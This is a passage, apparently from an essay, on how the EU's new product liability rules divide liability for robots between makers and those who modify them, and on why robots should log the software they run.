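Makers also fear paying for accidents they could not prevent. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after December 9, 2026, partly address this fear. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, takes on a maker's liability for it. A maker can remain liable for defects in software it still controls, including updates it sends years after the sale. Keeping remote control of a robot therefore carries legal risk, which gives makers a reason to give up some of that control. A court deciding who caused an injury would need to know what software the robot was running and who had installed it, so the robot should record this even when it works entirely offline.
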